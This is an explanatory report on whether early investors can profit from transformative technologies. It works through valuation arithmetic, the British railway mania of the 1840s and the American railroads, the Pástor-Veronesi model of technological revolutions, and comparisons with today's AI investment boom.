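# Can Early Investors Profit from Transformative Technologies?

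## What an early investor has to get right

A transformative technology is one that changes how much an economy can produce, as railways, electricity and computing did. Investors are now spending heavily on the expectation that artificial intelligence (AI) will be another. Each of these technologies had people who saw early that it would be important, and seeing that did not settle whether they made money. To profit, an early investor has to be right about four things:

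1. the technology will matter;
2. it will do so by roughly a certain date;
3. some asset that the investor can actually buy will gain from it;
4. the price of that asset does not already include the expected gain.

An early investor in aviation could be right about the technology and still choose a bad investment. *Mr. Buffett on the stock market* (Buffett and Loomis, 1999), an article that the journalist Carol Loomis distilled from talks by the investor Warren Buffett, reports that there were about 300 American aircraft makers between 1919 and 1939, of which only a handful survived. It also estimates that the country's airlines combined had made no cumulative profit by 1992. Flying changed the world, but its value capture, the share of a technology's benefits that makers and owners keep as profit, was dismal.

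Sometimes the right asset is not for sale. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI and share prices, points out that founders and early-stage investors hold much of the relevant AI equity, and that some of the firms may not exist yet.

The questions about the date and the price need a little arithmetic.

### What a price already includes

A share entitles its owner to a stream of future payments. Money that arrives later is worth less than money today, because today's money can earn something in the meantime and the later money may never come. The present value of a future payment is what it is worth today after allowing for both, and the discount rate is the yearly rate used to calculate it. At a discount rate of 10%, a payment of $100 due in ten years is worth $100/1.1¹⁰ today, or about $39, and one due in thirty years is worth less than $6.

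In theory, the price of a share is the sum of all its future payments, each converted this way:

P = D₁/(1+k) + D₂/(1+k)² + D₃/(1+k)³ + …

Here D₁ is the payment in year 1 and k is the discount rate. *Stock Valuation and Investor Expectations* (2025), an encyclopedia entry on valuation models, traces the idea to John Burr Williams in 1938. If the payments grow forever at a constant rate g, the sum simplifies to P = D₁/(k − g).

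At a discount rate of 10%, a share that pays $10 a year forever is worth $100. A share that pays only $1 next year, but whose payments grow 9% a year forever, is also worth $100, because $1/(0.10 − 0.09) = $100. After a year, the owner of the first share has $10 in cash and a share still worth $100. The owner of the second has $1 in cash and a share worth $109. Both have earned 10%, because investors knew about the second firm's growth and the $100 price already included it.

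That 10% is the normal return, the return an investor could expect elsewhere for the same risk. It is close to the historical return on American shares, which *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) puts at 9.8% a year since 1900, or 6.6% after inflation. An excess return is any return above the normal one. (Finance papers often use the term for the whole margin over a safe government bill, part of which is compensation for risk.) To earn more than the normal return, an early investor needs the technology to do better than the price assumes, which is a much harder test than doing well.

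*Stock Valuation and Investor Expectations* compares this to betting against the spread. If a team is the favourite by 13.5 points, a bet on it pays only if it wins by 14 or more, and knowing which team is better is no help. An investor can work out the spread for a share by running the valuation backwards. Suppose a firm reinvests all its profits in projects that return R a year, until competitors catch up after T years. Then

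T = ln(k × P/E) / ln((1+R)/(1+k))

where P/E is the share price divided by yearly earnings and k is the return that the buyer will get. For a share at 60 times earnings and projects that return 20%, the firm has to keep its advantage for 8.2 years to give the buyer a mere 5% a year. To give the buyer 10%, it needs 20.6 years. Several studies put the typical advantage at between 5 and 15 years, though newer ones find 18 to 30 among firms with brands, patents or other resources that rivals cannot get. So the buyer at 60 times earnings isn't necessarily wrong, but is betting on an unusual firm.

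Jeremy Siegel, a finance professor at Wharton, illustrates what he calls the growth trap by comparing IBM, which was at the cutting edge of computing in 1950, with Standard Oil of New Jersey. Over the next 53 years, IBM's revenue, dividends and earnings per share grew much faster. Yet Knowledge at Wharton reports that an investor who bought in 1950 would have earned 14.42% a year from Standard Oil and 13.83% from IBM. IBM's shares sold at an average of 27 times earnings, and Standard Oil's at 13.

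The example is less damning than the name suggests. By Siegel's figures, $1,000 invested in the whole market in 1950 would have grown to about $277,000, and the same sum in IBM to a little under $1 million. An investor who foresaw the computer age and bought IBM did very well, though not better than one who bought oil. Investors also don't reliably overpay for new industries. Technology shares returned 14.1% a year over the 29 years covered in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report reminds that hot tech doesn't equate with bubbles* (2026), against 10.0% for the American market. The same yearbook researchers warn in it that investors may sometimes underestimate new technologies too.

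### Are prices ever wrong?

The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that an investor can't beat the market. Eugene Fama's *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970) gives the standard definition of an efficient market as one in which prices always "fully reflect" available information. Competition among traders produces this result. If a public fact implies that a share will be worth more, traders who notice it buy, which raises the price until nobody else can profit from the fact. The economist John Cochrane, in Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize*, stresses how narrow the claim is. Efficient prices can crash without anyone having foreseen it, but they can't move in ways that people could have predicted from information already available.

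The evidence for this is good over short periods. Cochrane notes that trading rules and market newsletters have had essentially no forecasting power beyond luck, and that professional fund managers do not systematically beat a diversified passive portfolio. Inside information is one exception, since share prices jump when it comes out and so can't already have included it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013) explains that the whole market becomes fairly predictable over several years, because it tends to do badly after prices have been high relative to earnings. Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, adds that the strong form of the hypothesis assumes that information and trading cost nothing, which is never quite true. Informed traders also face limits to arbitrage, which are practical obstacles, such as client withdrawals, that stop them from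 correcting a price they know is wrong.

Fama pointed out in 1970 that to show an investor earned an excess return, you first have to know the normal return for that risk, which nobody observes directly. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that firms with more exposure to AI went on to earn higher returns than firms with less. The market may have been slow to see what AI would do, or AI exposure may carry a risk that investors cannot diversify away, in which case the extra return is compensation for bearing it. The paper leans towards the risk explanation, but allows that investors may also have revised their expectations about which firms AI would help. *Hedging the Singularity* suggests that people who fear losing their livelihoods to AI may buy AI shares as insurance, which would raise prices above what the profits alone justify. Investors who don't want that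 insurance would still pay for it in the share price, even if they were right about AI.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose the investor is right about the technology and the asset, and the market has underpriced the asset so badly that it will be worth ten times as much. The investor's annualised return depends on how long that takes. The annualised return is the constant yearly rate that would produce the same total gain over the same period, so for a tenfold gain after T years it is 10^(1/T) − 1.

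| Years until the tenfold gain | Annualised return |
|---|---|
| 2 | 216% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 30 | 8% |

American shares have historically returned 9.8% a year, a rate that multiplies money tenfold in just under 25 years. An investor who correctly predicts a tenfold gain therefore still does worse than the market if the gain takes longer than that. Over thirty years, an ordinary basket of shares earning the same rate would have grown more than sixteenfold.

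Some owners can't wait even that long, because their assets wear out. *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) estimates that six large technology companies have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion in revenue from it. The companies expect their chips to earn money for only five or six years. On that schedule, the paper calculates, they need $2.4 trillion in revenue over the next six years to break even, and $3.8 trillion to match what their existing businesses earn. Electricity supplied 5% of American mechanical power in 1900 and took another thirty years to reach 80%. If AI spread at that pace, it would still count as a transformative technology, but today's chips would wear out long before it finished spreading.

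Bernstein and Cummings conclude that AI is a bubble, but say they may be wrong. They first called it a bubble in October 2025, and AI shares had risen by more than 25% by the time they wrote again in September 2026. Investors can also lose money by betting against a technology too early.

### Putting a date on an exponential

How well can anyone know the date? Many forecasts of technology assume exponential improvement, with some measure x growing from its present level x₀ at a continuous rate g, so that x = x₀e^(gt). The time to reach a target X is then

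T = ln(X/x₀) / g

A thousandfold improvement takes 13.8 years if g is 0.5 (growth of about 65% a year) and 17.3 years if g is 0.4 (about 49% a year). Two forecasters with these estimates would probably agree on the overall trend, but a tenfold gain returns about 18% a year if it arrives in 13.8 years and about 14% a year if it takes 17.3.

An error in the target changes the wait much less than an error in the rate. At g = 0.5, the wait grows by only 1.4 years if the technology turns out to need a two-thousandfold improvement to be useful, rather than a thousandfold one. A rate one-fifth lower than expected, as above, adds 3.5 years.

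For many technologies, exponential improvement is a decent description of the past. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested whether it could also predict the costs of 53 technologies. For successive past dates, they fitted a trend to the preceding few years, forecast costs up to twenty years ahead and compared the forecasts with what happened. The method worked reasonably well, in that they could predict how large the errors would be. For example, solar modules had become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980, and Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

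The forecast errors were large, though, and grew with the length of the forecast. With a trend fitted over m years, the average squared error τ years ahead grew roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/m. The τ comes from new shocks that accumulate over the forecast period, and the τ²/m comes from misjudging the rate at the start. With five years of data and a twenty-year forecast, those terms are 20 and 80, so most of the squared error comes from a slightly wrong g. Past about eleven years, there was also some sign, on thinner data, that progress came a little slower than forecast, an error that works against an early investor.

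The same sensitivity appears in forecasts of AI. The research organisation METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the system has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days if the trend starts in 2019, 131 days if it starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so it would take 5.4, 3.6 or 2.4 years. More data from the same test won't easily settle which rate is right, because METR warned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An investor would also have to guess which companies would make money at which time horizons.

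### When the profits come late

Dates matter most for assets whose gains are back-loaded, meaning that most of the profit arrives late. Consider a firm whose profit in year t is 1.3^t, in whatever units you like. Profit grows 30% a year for twenty years and then stays constant forever, and the owners receive all of it. At a discount rate of 10%, the firm is worth about 460. The first ten years, which is as far as most people would care to forecast, supply about 6% of that. Here is what happens to the value if one assumption changes:

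| Assumption | Value | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Growth for 20 years, discounted at 10% | 460 | |
| Growth ends after 15 years | 196 | −57% |
| The same profits, all five years later | 285 | −38% |
| Discount rate of 11% | 369 | −20% |

A rise in the discount rate alone can outweigh a correct forecast of growth. According to Buffett and Loomis, American output grew by 370% in dollar terms between the end of 1964 and the end of 1981, while the Dow Jones index of leading shares went from 874.12 to 875.00. They attribute this mainly to the rise in the yield on long-term government bonds from just over 4% to more than 15%. More recently, in October 2026, a strategist at the bank UBS warned in MarketWatch's *AI stocks haven't played by the normal valuation rules* (2026) that expensive AI shares were starting to lag because interest rates had risen.

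Somebody who pays 460 for the firm and gets exactly the growth they expected, 30% a year for 20 years, earns the normal return of 10% a year. If growth stops after year 15 instead, the buyer collects the profits up to then and is left with a firm worth 512, which is its final profit of 51 a year divided by 10%. Profit has grown fifty-fold, but the buyer has earned about 3.4% a year, much less than an index fund would normally have returned. The buyer was right about the technology, the firm and the growth rate, but expected the growth to last five years longer than it did.

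Estimates of what delay costs real AI businesses are of a similar size. 华尔街见闻's *从故事到估值* ("From Story to Valuation"), a mid-2026 column on a Chinese financial news site, models the AI businesses of the big cloud companies and model developers, which by its estimate the market values at $5.5 trillion. Each year's delay in the take-off of demand removes $0.3–0.8 trillion, or 5–15%, of that value. Delaying all the profits in the table by one year removes 9%. The companies in the column also have to keep replacing worn-out chips while they wait, so each year of delay costs them more if they have built more.

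### The recognition date

An investor can also profit when the market underestimates how long growth will last. Suppose the market expects fifteen years of growth and prices the firm at 196, while one investor correctly expects twenty. If everybody else comes to agree within a year, the price rises to reflect the longer growth and the investor makes 158% in that year. If they agree only at the end of year 15, when it becomes clear that profits will keep growing, the investor earns about 17% a year. That is still well above the normal return, but the investor has to hold the share for fifteen years while others think it is correctly priced.

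The recognition date, the time by which most investors accept that a technology will matter, separates the two outcomes. Acceptance spreads gradually, so any single date is a simplification, and each case needs a named event to mark it, such as a share offering, a product launch or a set of company results. Before that date, knowing that the technology will matter may be worth a lot. Afterwards the price already reflects that knowledge, and an investor needs to know something more specific, such as how long the growth will last or which firm will keep the profits. The same four questions, about the technology, the date, the asset and the price, apply to each of the eight cases that follow, starting with the British railways of the 1840s.

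## British railways in the 1840s

The first railway to link two cities by steam, the Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830 and was soon profitable. In 1842 it was one of five British lines that paid dividends of at least 10% of the face value of their shares, according to Songs from the Age of Steam's *Railway mania*, and several others paid 5% or more. Government bonds paid a little over 3%.

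By the late 1830s Britain had 2,000 miles of track, and the journey from London to Glasgow had fallen to 24 hours, according to the investment firm Winton (2018). Many people thought the network was complete, and the *Railway Times* asked what more any reasonable man could want. Much of the opposition to railways had faded by the early 1840s, and Queen Victoria's first train journey, in 1842, made them fashionable. This report uses that journey as the recognition date. After it, an investor who concluded that railways would transform Britain shared that view with most other investors.

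The boom came after that date. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010) writes that it was by many measures the greatest technology mania in history, and that its collapse was one of the greatest financial crashes.

### Partly paid shares

Each new line needed its own Act of Parliament, and promoters sold shares before the Act had passed. The shares were partly paid. The buyer of a £20 share might put down £2 and owe the other £18, which the company would demand in instalments, known as calls, as it bought land and laid track.

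Suppose investors decided a share in the finished railway would be worth £22. The £2 stake would be worth £4, so a 10% rise in the value of the railway would have doubled the buyer's money. This is leverage, which usually means investing with borrowed money, and it multiplies losses too. If investors decided the finished share would be worth £17, the stake would be worth less than nothing, because the holder still owed £18 on the share. Companies could sue holders who did not pay, or confiscate their shares.

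Small deposits let one investor back several lines, and let promoters start many more lines than savers could easily finance. *Railway Mania*, an article on the bubble, reports that share prices roughly doubled in a few years. Parliament authorised about 3,000 miles of track in 1845, roughly as much as in the previous fifteen years combined, and about 4,500 more in 1846. Companies built only about two thirds of the track it authorised.

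### The fall

Odlyzko reports that the best-known index of railway share prices stood at 167.9 in the summer of 1845. In October the Bank of England raised its interest rate from 2.5% to 3%, and railway shares began to fall. Most of the railway construction was still to come. Construction spending peaked in 1847, two years after share prices did. By Odlyzko's count, railway labourers then outnumbered the British Army by about two to one.

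Shareholders paid for this work through calls on shares that were already losing value, and many had to sell some of their shares to pay the calls on others. Today's investors face similar demands in margin calls, when a lender requires more collateral because an investment bought with borrowed money has fallen in value. Railway calls, however, followed the builders' timetable, regardless of the share price. A wider financial crisis struck in the autumn of 1847, followed by the steepest part of the decline, which Property Chronicle dates to 1847–49. The index was at 60.5 at the end of 1849, down 64% from its peak, and the decline stopped in 1850. If prices had only doubled during the boom, they ended about a quarter below where they had started.

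Odlyzko equates the amount invested in railways over about five years to $4–5 trillion in the United States today, relative to the size of the economy. Most of the money came from private individuals. By 1850 the United Kingdom had about 6,600 miles of railway, and the companies had raised about £240 million.

Those lines took in roughly £13 million in 1850. If running costs used up 40% of that, as was typical, the owners were left with about £8 million, or 3.3% of the money they had put in. To pay 10% on that capital, the railways would have needed receipts of £40 million, about three times the actual figure. The best lines did better than the average, but their dividends fell too. The London and North Western, formed in 1846 from three of the five lines that had been paying 10%, had roughly halved its dividend by 1850.

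Railway companies had no clear accounting standards, as Odlyzko notes, and in 1849 shareholders' inquiries found that companies run by George Hudson, the most powerful railway promoter of the day, had paid some of their earlier dividends out of capital rather than profit. The Brontë sisters owned shares in one of his lines, the York and North Midland, which was another of the five.

### Three buyers

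The price index leaves out dividends, which were a large part of railway investors' returns. A hypothetical share in one of the successful early lines can illustrate their effect. It costs £100 at the end of 1830 and pays £10 a year through 1846, then £8, £7 and £5 in the next three years, roughly matching the London and North Western's dividend. In the summer of 1845 it sells for £200, because buyers accept a 5% yield. It then falls by 64%, like the index, to £72 at the end of 1849.

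| Buyer | Price paid | What the buyer gets | Annualised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line, sold at the 1845 peak | £100 | £145 in dividends, £200 from the sale | about 13% |
| First line, held to the end of 1849 | £100 | £180 in dividends, a share worth £72 | about 9% |
| At the 1845 peak, held to the end of 1849 | £200 | £35 in dividends, a share worth £72 | about −15% |
| After the crash | £72 | £5 a year | about 7%, if the price and dividend hold |

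The first buyer does well even after holding through the whole crash, because the dividends have already repaid the cost of the share. That buyer also took the largest risk, since nobody in 1830 knew whether a steam railway between cities would be profitable. The example assumes that the buyer picked a line that eventually paid 10%, when several others were paying half that.

Investors who bought at the peak were right about the technology, as passenger journeys roughly tripled between 1843 and 1850, to about 73 million a year. But they had paid a price that made sense only if a 10% dividend lasted, and from the bottom the index had to rise 178% to get back to its peak. A £20 share in a new line that followed the index down was worth £7.20 by the end of 1849, after the holder had paid every call. Buyers of new lines could do much worse if the line was never built, because lawyers and surveyors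 had often spent much of the deposit.

Investors who bought railway shares after the crash needed no special insight into railways. By then everyone knew that the lines worked and roughly what they earned, and share prices no longer reflected hopes of anything better. The shares yielded 7%, more than double the yield on government bonds. Buyers did need cash, which people who had been meeting calls on their shares for four years tended not to have.

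Passengers and freight customers benefited without owning railway shares. The journey from London to Glasgow had taken close to two days by the fastest mail coaches, but took 24 hours by the end of the 1830s. An Act of 1844 required new railway companies to run at least one train a day for third-class passengers, at no more than a penny a mile. It also let the government revise a new company's charges after 21 years if its profits reached 10%. Where two companies built lines between the same towns, competition lowered charges for coal and goods at the expense of both companies' shareholders.

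Odlyzko thinks it is easy to argue that the mania benefited the British economy as a whole. Shareholders paid for an enormous network, and in 1850 they earned about 3% on what it had cost them. They captured a small share of the value it created, though a larger share than investors in aviation did.

The network was also wasteful. Odlyzko (2016) points out that Britain built much of it when people knew little about how far the technology would improve or how much demand there would be. He suspects that central planning would have produced an even less efficient network, because the planners would have shared everyone else's mistaken ideas.

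### Could investors have known?

*Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, by the finance scholars Gareth Campbell and John Turner of Queen's University Belfast, finds from records of who invested that very few investors were new and gullible. In the traditional story, unscrupulous dealers took money from such investors, whom they called "flats". Railway insiders put in large amounts of their own money, and their investments performed no better than those of other experienced investors. If insiders had been knowingly selling bad shares to the public, they should have done better.

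So the people who lost money were mostly not fools, and the dispute is about whether they made a reasonable mistake.

Odlyzko argues that trustworthy figures available at the time showed that demand for rail transport would be too low to produce the profits investors expected. Investors, including Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill, ignored these figures for years, until the new lines opened and the expected traffic did not appear. Odlyzko calls this a collective hallucination and considers it convincing evidence that the market was inefficient. The rough calculation above, which showed that receipts would have had to triple, is an example of this kind of reasoning, though it uses figures from 1850 that nobody had in 1845.

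The mania did have critics, but many of them worried about how the country would fund the railways, not whether the finished lines would have enough passengers. In March 1846, more than six months after share prices had peaked, *The Economist* warned that railway spending was far greater than the country could afford. Anyone who saw the money continue to arrive had a reason to disregard this warning.

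Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, gives a more forgiving account, in which investors acted sensibly on expectations that were accurate only in the short term. He compared share prices with the dividends that companies went on to pay, and found that investors had predicted short-term changes in dividends but not longer-term ones. Once he allowed for short-term growth, railway shares were priced consistently with other shares throughout the boom and the bust.

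The imaginary share helps to show why this is plausible. Its price fell from £200 to £72. If buyers had still accepted a 5% yield, the fall in the dividend from £10 to £5 would have cut the price to £100. The rest of the drop came from buyers demanding a yield of nearly 7%, perhaps because they now knew that railway dividends could fall. Sane buyers could have paid £200 in 1845 if they believed that a dividend which had been steady for over a decade would stay where it was.

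Campbell and Turner (2010), in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, also tested a different rational explanation for the railway bubble, based on a model by Pástor and Veronesi that the next section explains. When a technology is small, investors can diversify away its risk by owning other things. When the whole economy comes to depend on it, they no longer can, so they demand a higher return and prices fall, even though the technology has succeeded. Campbell and Turner built a daily share index for 1843 to 1850 and found little evidence that this caused the bubble.

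Odlyzko's evidence and Campbell's can both be right because they address slightly different claims. Campbell shows that railways were priced in line with other shares, given what was about to happen to dividends. Odlyzko argues that investors misjudged what would happen later, once several thousand miles of new track had opened. If the demand figures were public and as reliable as he believes, investors who looked only a year or two ahead were ignoring available information, which shouldn't happen in an efficient market. Campbell's method is also most informative about lines that were already paying dividends. The case for a collective mistake is stronger for lines that existed only as plans, because they had no dividends to forecast.

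However, the trustworthy figures are much easier to pick out in hindsight. Odlyzko describes the correct views in the 1840s as rare and contrarian. Railway shares were not obviously mispriced at the peak by the usual comparisons, and insiders, who should have had the best information about traffic, lost money along with everyone else. Insiders also had the strongest reasons to believe in their own lines, so their losses are weaker evidence than they first appear. Someone could probably have foreseen the problem in 1845, but almost nobody seems to have done so, and a sceptic would probably have struggled to convince other investors that the figures mattered more than fifteen years of good dividends.

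### How typical were the railways?

Warnings about new technologies usually cite the railways alongside a few other famous cases. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, compared the building of AI infrastructure with the booms in canals, railways and the internet. All three booms ended with investment falling, according to Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026). These cases are famous partly because they ended badly, so an investor can't use them to estimate how often booms do.

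That requires a list of technologies chosen without looking at how their shares performed. The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* reports a 2018 academic study that came close. It found bubbles in 37 of 51 innovations from 1825 to 2000, or 73%. Most of the technologies spread anyway.

William Gildea's *Borrowed Time* (2026) has the largest sample, covering nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. Warren and Gildea (2026) summarise it in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*. Gildea found about 200 booms that needed a physical buildout, as railways did, and three in four of them ended in a bust. In those busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of the peak. Railway shares fell slightly more, but took more than four years.

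The 58% figure is the median fall among the busts only. If prices fell by less than that after the booms that avoided a bust, then about three in eight of all buildout booms were followed by a fall of 58% or more, which is much less alarming than the two headline figures together suggest. The fall is also measured from the peak, which investors can identify only afterwards. Somebody who bought two years before the peak may have lost much less, or nothing.

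The main advantage of a list of 800 is that it is long enough to include many technologies that nobody now remembers. But the result depends on what Gildea counted as a boom, and the summary does not give the rule. Old share prices are easier to find for companies that newspapers wrote about, and newspapers wrote about crashes. If quiet booms that faded gradually are missing from the record, the three-in-four figure is too high.

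Deutsche Bank published a narrower study in December 2026, covering 19 technologies over more than 200 years, from railways to electricity to semiconductors. 中金在线's *AI股大幅回撤逼近？* (2026) ("Is a Big Fall in AI Shares Near?"), a Chinese news report on the study, lists five signals that the bank looks for:

1. shares in the leading firms have doubled in two years;
2. they have beaten the rest of the market by at least 50% over the same period;
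3. their price relative to average past earnings is more than 1.5 times its 20-year average;
4. an index weighted towards the largest of these firms has beaten an equally weighted one by 25% in two years;
5. the number of such firms on the market has doubled in three years.

AI shares currently meet the first three. In past cycles with three signals, the median fall from peak to trough was 67%. The analysts add that past shake-outs usually needed an outside trigger, such as a recession or a shortage of funding, and they don't expect either soon. The railways fit this pattern, as interest rates rose in 1845 and a financial crisis followed in 1847. At their height, railways made up nearly 80% of the value of the 100 largest companies, against about 30% for AI now.

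The bank also found that shares linked to earlier information technologies tended to peak, relative to the market, about 5.4 years after the technology's launch. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, that would be the spring of 2028. But this figure covers only the information technologies among the 19, and the 67% covers only the cycles that had three signals, so each median may be based on only a few cases. If the bank chose its thresholds by looking at the same history, they will also fit the past better than they predict the future. Werther (2026), in *Achtung*, quotes the analysts as saying that history does not necessarily point to an imminent crash.

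Another problem is that the list of 19 contains only technologies that changed the economy, and nobody could have written it in advance. An investor in 1845 had to choose among railways and other promising inventions, some of which came to nothing, and the sample omits the losses on those. The bank's figures are therefore too optimistic in this respect for somebody trying to profit from a technology before it succeeds.

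In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), the business scholars Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch tried to avoid the problem of famous cases by comparing 88 major technologies from a 150-year period, whether or not a bubble had formed. Four things made a bubble more likely: high uncertainty about how the technology would make money, a supply of novice investors, publicly traded companies that specialised in the technology, and a good story about it. Like Deutsche Bank's, their sample consists of technologies that turned out to matter, but this is less of a problem because they compare those technologies with each other.

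The railways had the uncertainty, the specialised companies and the story. It is less clear that they had the novices, since Campbell and Turner found few naive investors. AI also has specialised companies, now that investors can buy shares in firms that do little else. Warren and Gildea list this as one of two traits that AI shares with past busts. The other is that outside money, much of it debt, is funding the construction.

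They see one important difference from past busts, in which companies built ahead of paying customers. By their estimate, revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. Revenue would have to grow by 64% a year to cover the cost of those that companies have committed to build over the next two years. British railways in 1845 were also comfortably covering their costs on the lines that were open.

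A crash does not determine how an industry's shares perform in the long run. Cambridge Judge Business School reports that American railroad shares have outperformed the American market since 1900, even though railroads shrank from 63% of the market's value to 1%.

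## American railroads and a model in which prices fall although the technology succeeds

The United States had 23 miles of railroad in 1830, 9,021 in 1850 and 30,626 in 1860, by which time trains had taken much of the passenger traffic from canals and river steamers. An investor who foresaw this growth and held railroad shares through the 1850s would have done poorly. Railroad share prices fell by 58% between June 1853 and October 1857, while other shares fell by 34%. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, calculated these declines and proposed that share prices can fall because a technology is succeeding, even if no one behaves foolishly.

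In the 1830s and 1840s it was far from obvious that railroads would succeed. Waterways were much cheaper and still carried most freight in the late 1840s. A reasonable recognition date is 1856, when the first railroad bridge crossed the Mississippi and the Illinois Central, then the longest railroad in the world, was complete. British railway shares boomed after their recognition date, but American railroad shares were already falling in 1856 and reached their low in 1857.

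### How the model works

The model has an old economy, which uses the existing technology and holds practically all the wealth, and a new economy of a few firms that use the new technology. The new economy is so small that its results don't affect anybody's total wealth. A single investor represents all investors and owns everything. This investor dislikes risk and cares only about their wealth at a final date, 30 years away.

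The old economy's capital B grows at a rate ρ, its productivity:

dB = ρB dt

Productivity fluctuates around a long-run average ρ̄. Shocks push it away, and it drifts back at a speed φ:

dρ = φ(ρ̄ − ρ) dt + σ dZ

Here dt is a short interval of time, dZ is a random shock and σ sets the size of the shocks. If the old economy adopts the new technology, the long-run average changes from ρ̄ to ρ̄ + ψ. Everything turns on ψ, the productivity gain, which nobody can observe. At the start it is as likely to be negative as positive, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. (The average ρ̄ is about 12%.)

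The investor learns about ψ by watching the new firms, whose results are noisy. Call the investor's best guess ψ̂ and the uncertainty around it σ̂. After t years of watching,

1/σ̂ₜ² = 1/σ̂₀² + (φ/σ_N)² t

where σ_N is the noise in the new firms' results. With the numbers that Pástor and Veronesi use, eight years of watching reduces the uncertainty only from 4.0 to 3.5 points. The investor then decides whether to convert the whole economy, which uses up a fraction κ of its capital and is irreversible. Pástor and Veronesi compare this to dating somebody before marrying them. The investor adopts the technology if

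ψ̂ ≥ −ln(1−κ)/A + ½(γ−1)Aσ̂²

where γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. A is a little less than τ, the number of years left for the technology to pay off (exactly, A = τ − (1 − e^(−φτ))/φ). The first term spreads the cost of conversion over those years, and the second is compensation for risk. If κ is 10%, γ is 4 and 21 years remain, the technology has to promise about 3.9 extra points of productivity a year. Only 0.6 of that covers the conversion cost. About 2% of the technologies in the simulations clear this hurdle.

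### Two opposing forces on the price

While the technology is small, the uncertainty about ψ is idiosyncratic risk, which is particular to one firm or technology. Investors can largely remove it by holding many assets, so they need no extra return for bearing it. The uncertainty also makes the new shares more valuable, because growth compounds and a lucky outcome adds more than an unlucky one takes away. *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out*, a column by Justin Fox in Advisor Perspectives, illustrates this with the constant-growth formula. At a discount rate of 10%, a share whose $1 dividend grows 5% a year for certain is worth $20. If the growth rate is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the share is worth $55.56.

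If the technology spreads through the whole economy, the same uncertainty becomes systematic risk, an economy-wide risk that investors cannot diversify away. If ψ turns out to be low, the new firms will do badly at the same time as investors' other assets. They therefore want a higher return for holding the new firms' shares, so the discount rate rises and share prices fall.

Good news about the technology therefore pushes the price up by raising expected profits and down by making adoption more likely. The first effect is stronger early on, when adoption is unlikely, but the second can be stronger close to the adoption decision.

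The second effect can be very large. Pástor and Veronesi (2008) give the full pricing formulas in *Technical Appendix to Accompany Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*. For a technology at the hurdle, the new firms' price if the economy adopts it is the price if the economy doesn't, multiplied by e^(−γA²σ̂²). With the numbers above, this factor is about 0.2, so the shares are worth about 80% less under adoption, although expected profits are the same either way.

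The new firms get nothing in return, because they already use the technology. Pástor and Veronesi mention Amazon, which used the internet early but did not own it. The model leaves out firms that sell the technology to everyone else and would gain a new source of profit from its adoption.

### A worked example

A simpler example shows how this works. Suppose the investor will end up with 101 if the technology stays small, a number chosen to make the prices come out round. If the whole economy adopts the technology, the investor will end up with 160 if it works well and 80 if it works badly. A share in a new firm will pay 240 if the technology works well and 40 if it works badly. The interest rate is zero. The investor's satisfaction is −1/wealth, which is the model's formula with γ = 2, so an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone with 80 as to someone with 160.

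Results come in two rounds. The first is equally likely to be promising or disappointing. If it is disappointing, the results show that the technology works badly, and the share is worth 40. If it is promising, the second round is equally likely to put the chance that the technology works well at 50% or 40%.

When the chance of success is 40%, the investor prefers the certain 101 and the technology stays small. The share pays 120 on average and is worth that much because its risk is idiosyncratic. When the chance rises to 50%, the investor adopts the technology. The share's average payoff rises to 140, but it now pays least when the investor is poorest. The bad outcome therefore counts four times as much as the good one, and the price falls to (240 + 4 × 40)/5 = 80.

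After a promising first round, the share will go to 80 or 120 with equal chance, so it is worth about 100. At the start it is worth about 70, halfway between 100 and 40.

| What happens | Chance | Start | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promising, then strong: everybody adopts | 25% | 70 | 100 | 80 |
| Promising, then slightly weaker: stays small | 25% | 70 | 100 | 120 |
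| Disappointing | 50% | 70 | 40 | 40 |

An investor who pays 100 does not expect a fall, since the price is as likely to rise by 20 as to drop by 20. But a historian who studies technologies that transformed the economy looks only at the first row, and sees a rise of 43% followed by a fall of 20%. Pástor and Veronesi likewise found that average returns across their 50,000 simulations matched what investors had expected. The rise and fall appeared when they sorted the simulations by whether the technology had been adopted, which investors at the time could not do.

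This is discouraging for someone who buys early. In the example, a buyer who pays 70 and holds to the end earns 21% on average, all of it compensation for the systematic risk in the first row. A buyer who somehow knows that the whole economy will adopt the technology, but not whether it will work well, makes 43% by selling after round one and 14% by waiting until the market agrees. Someone who learns this when the price is 100 should sell, and perhaps buy again at 80. Being right about the technology is then profitable only for someone who also knows when to sell, and the model gives little help with the timing. The fall in the new firms' valuations takes five years in the average simulated revolution, but less than 2.6 years in a tenth of them.

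### Evidence from railroads and the internet

Pástor and Veronesi tested the model on American railroad shares from 1830 to 1861 and on internet-era shares from 1992 to 2005. They treated railroad shares as the new economy for the first period and the technology-heavy NASDAQ index as the new economy for the second, with other shares as the old economy.

Beta measures how much a share tends to move when the rest of the market moves by 1%. The model's most distinctive prediction is that the new shares' beta should rise steeply just before adoption if the technology's risk is becoming systematic. Volatility, the size of the swings in returns over a year, should also rise for all shares, and more for the new ones.

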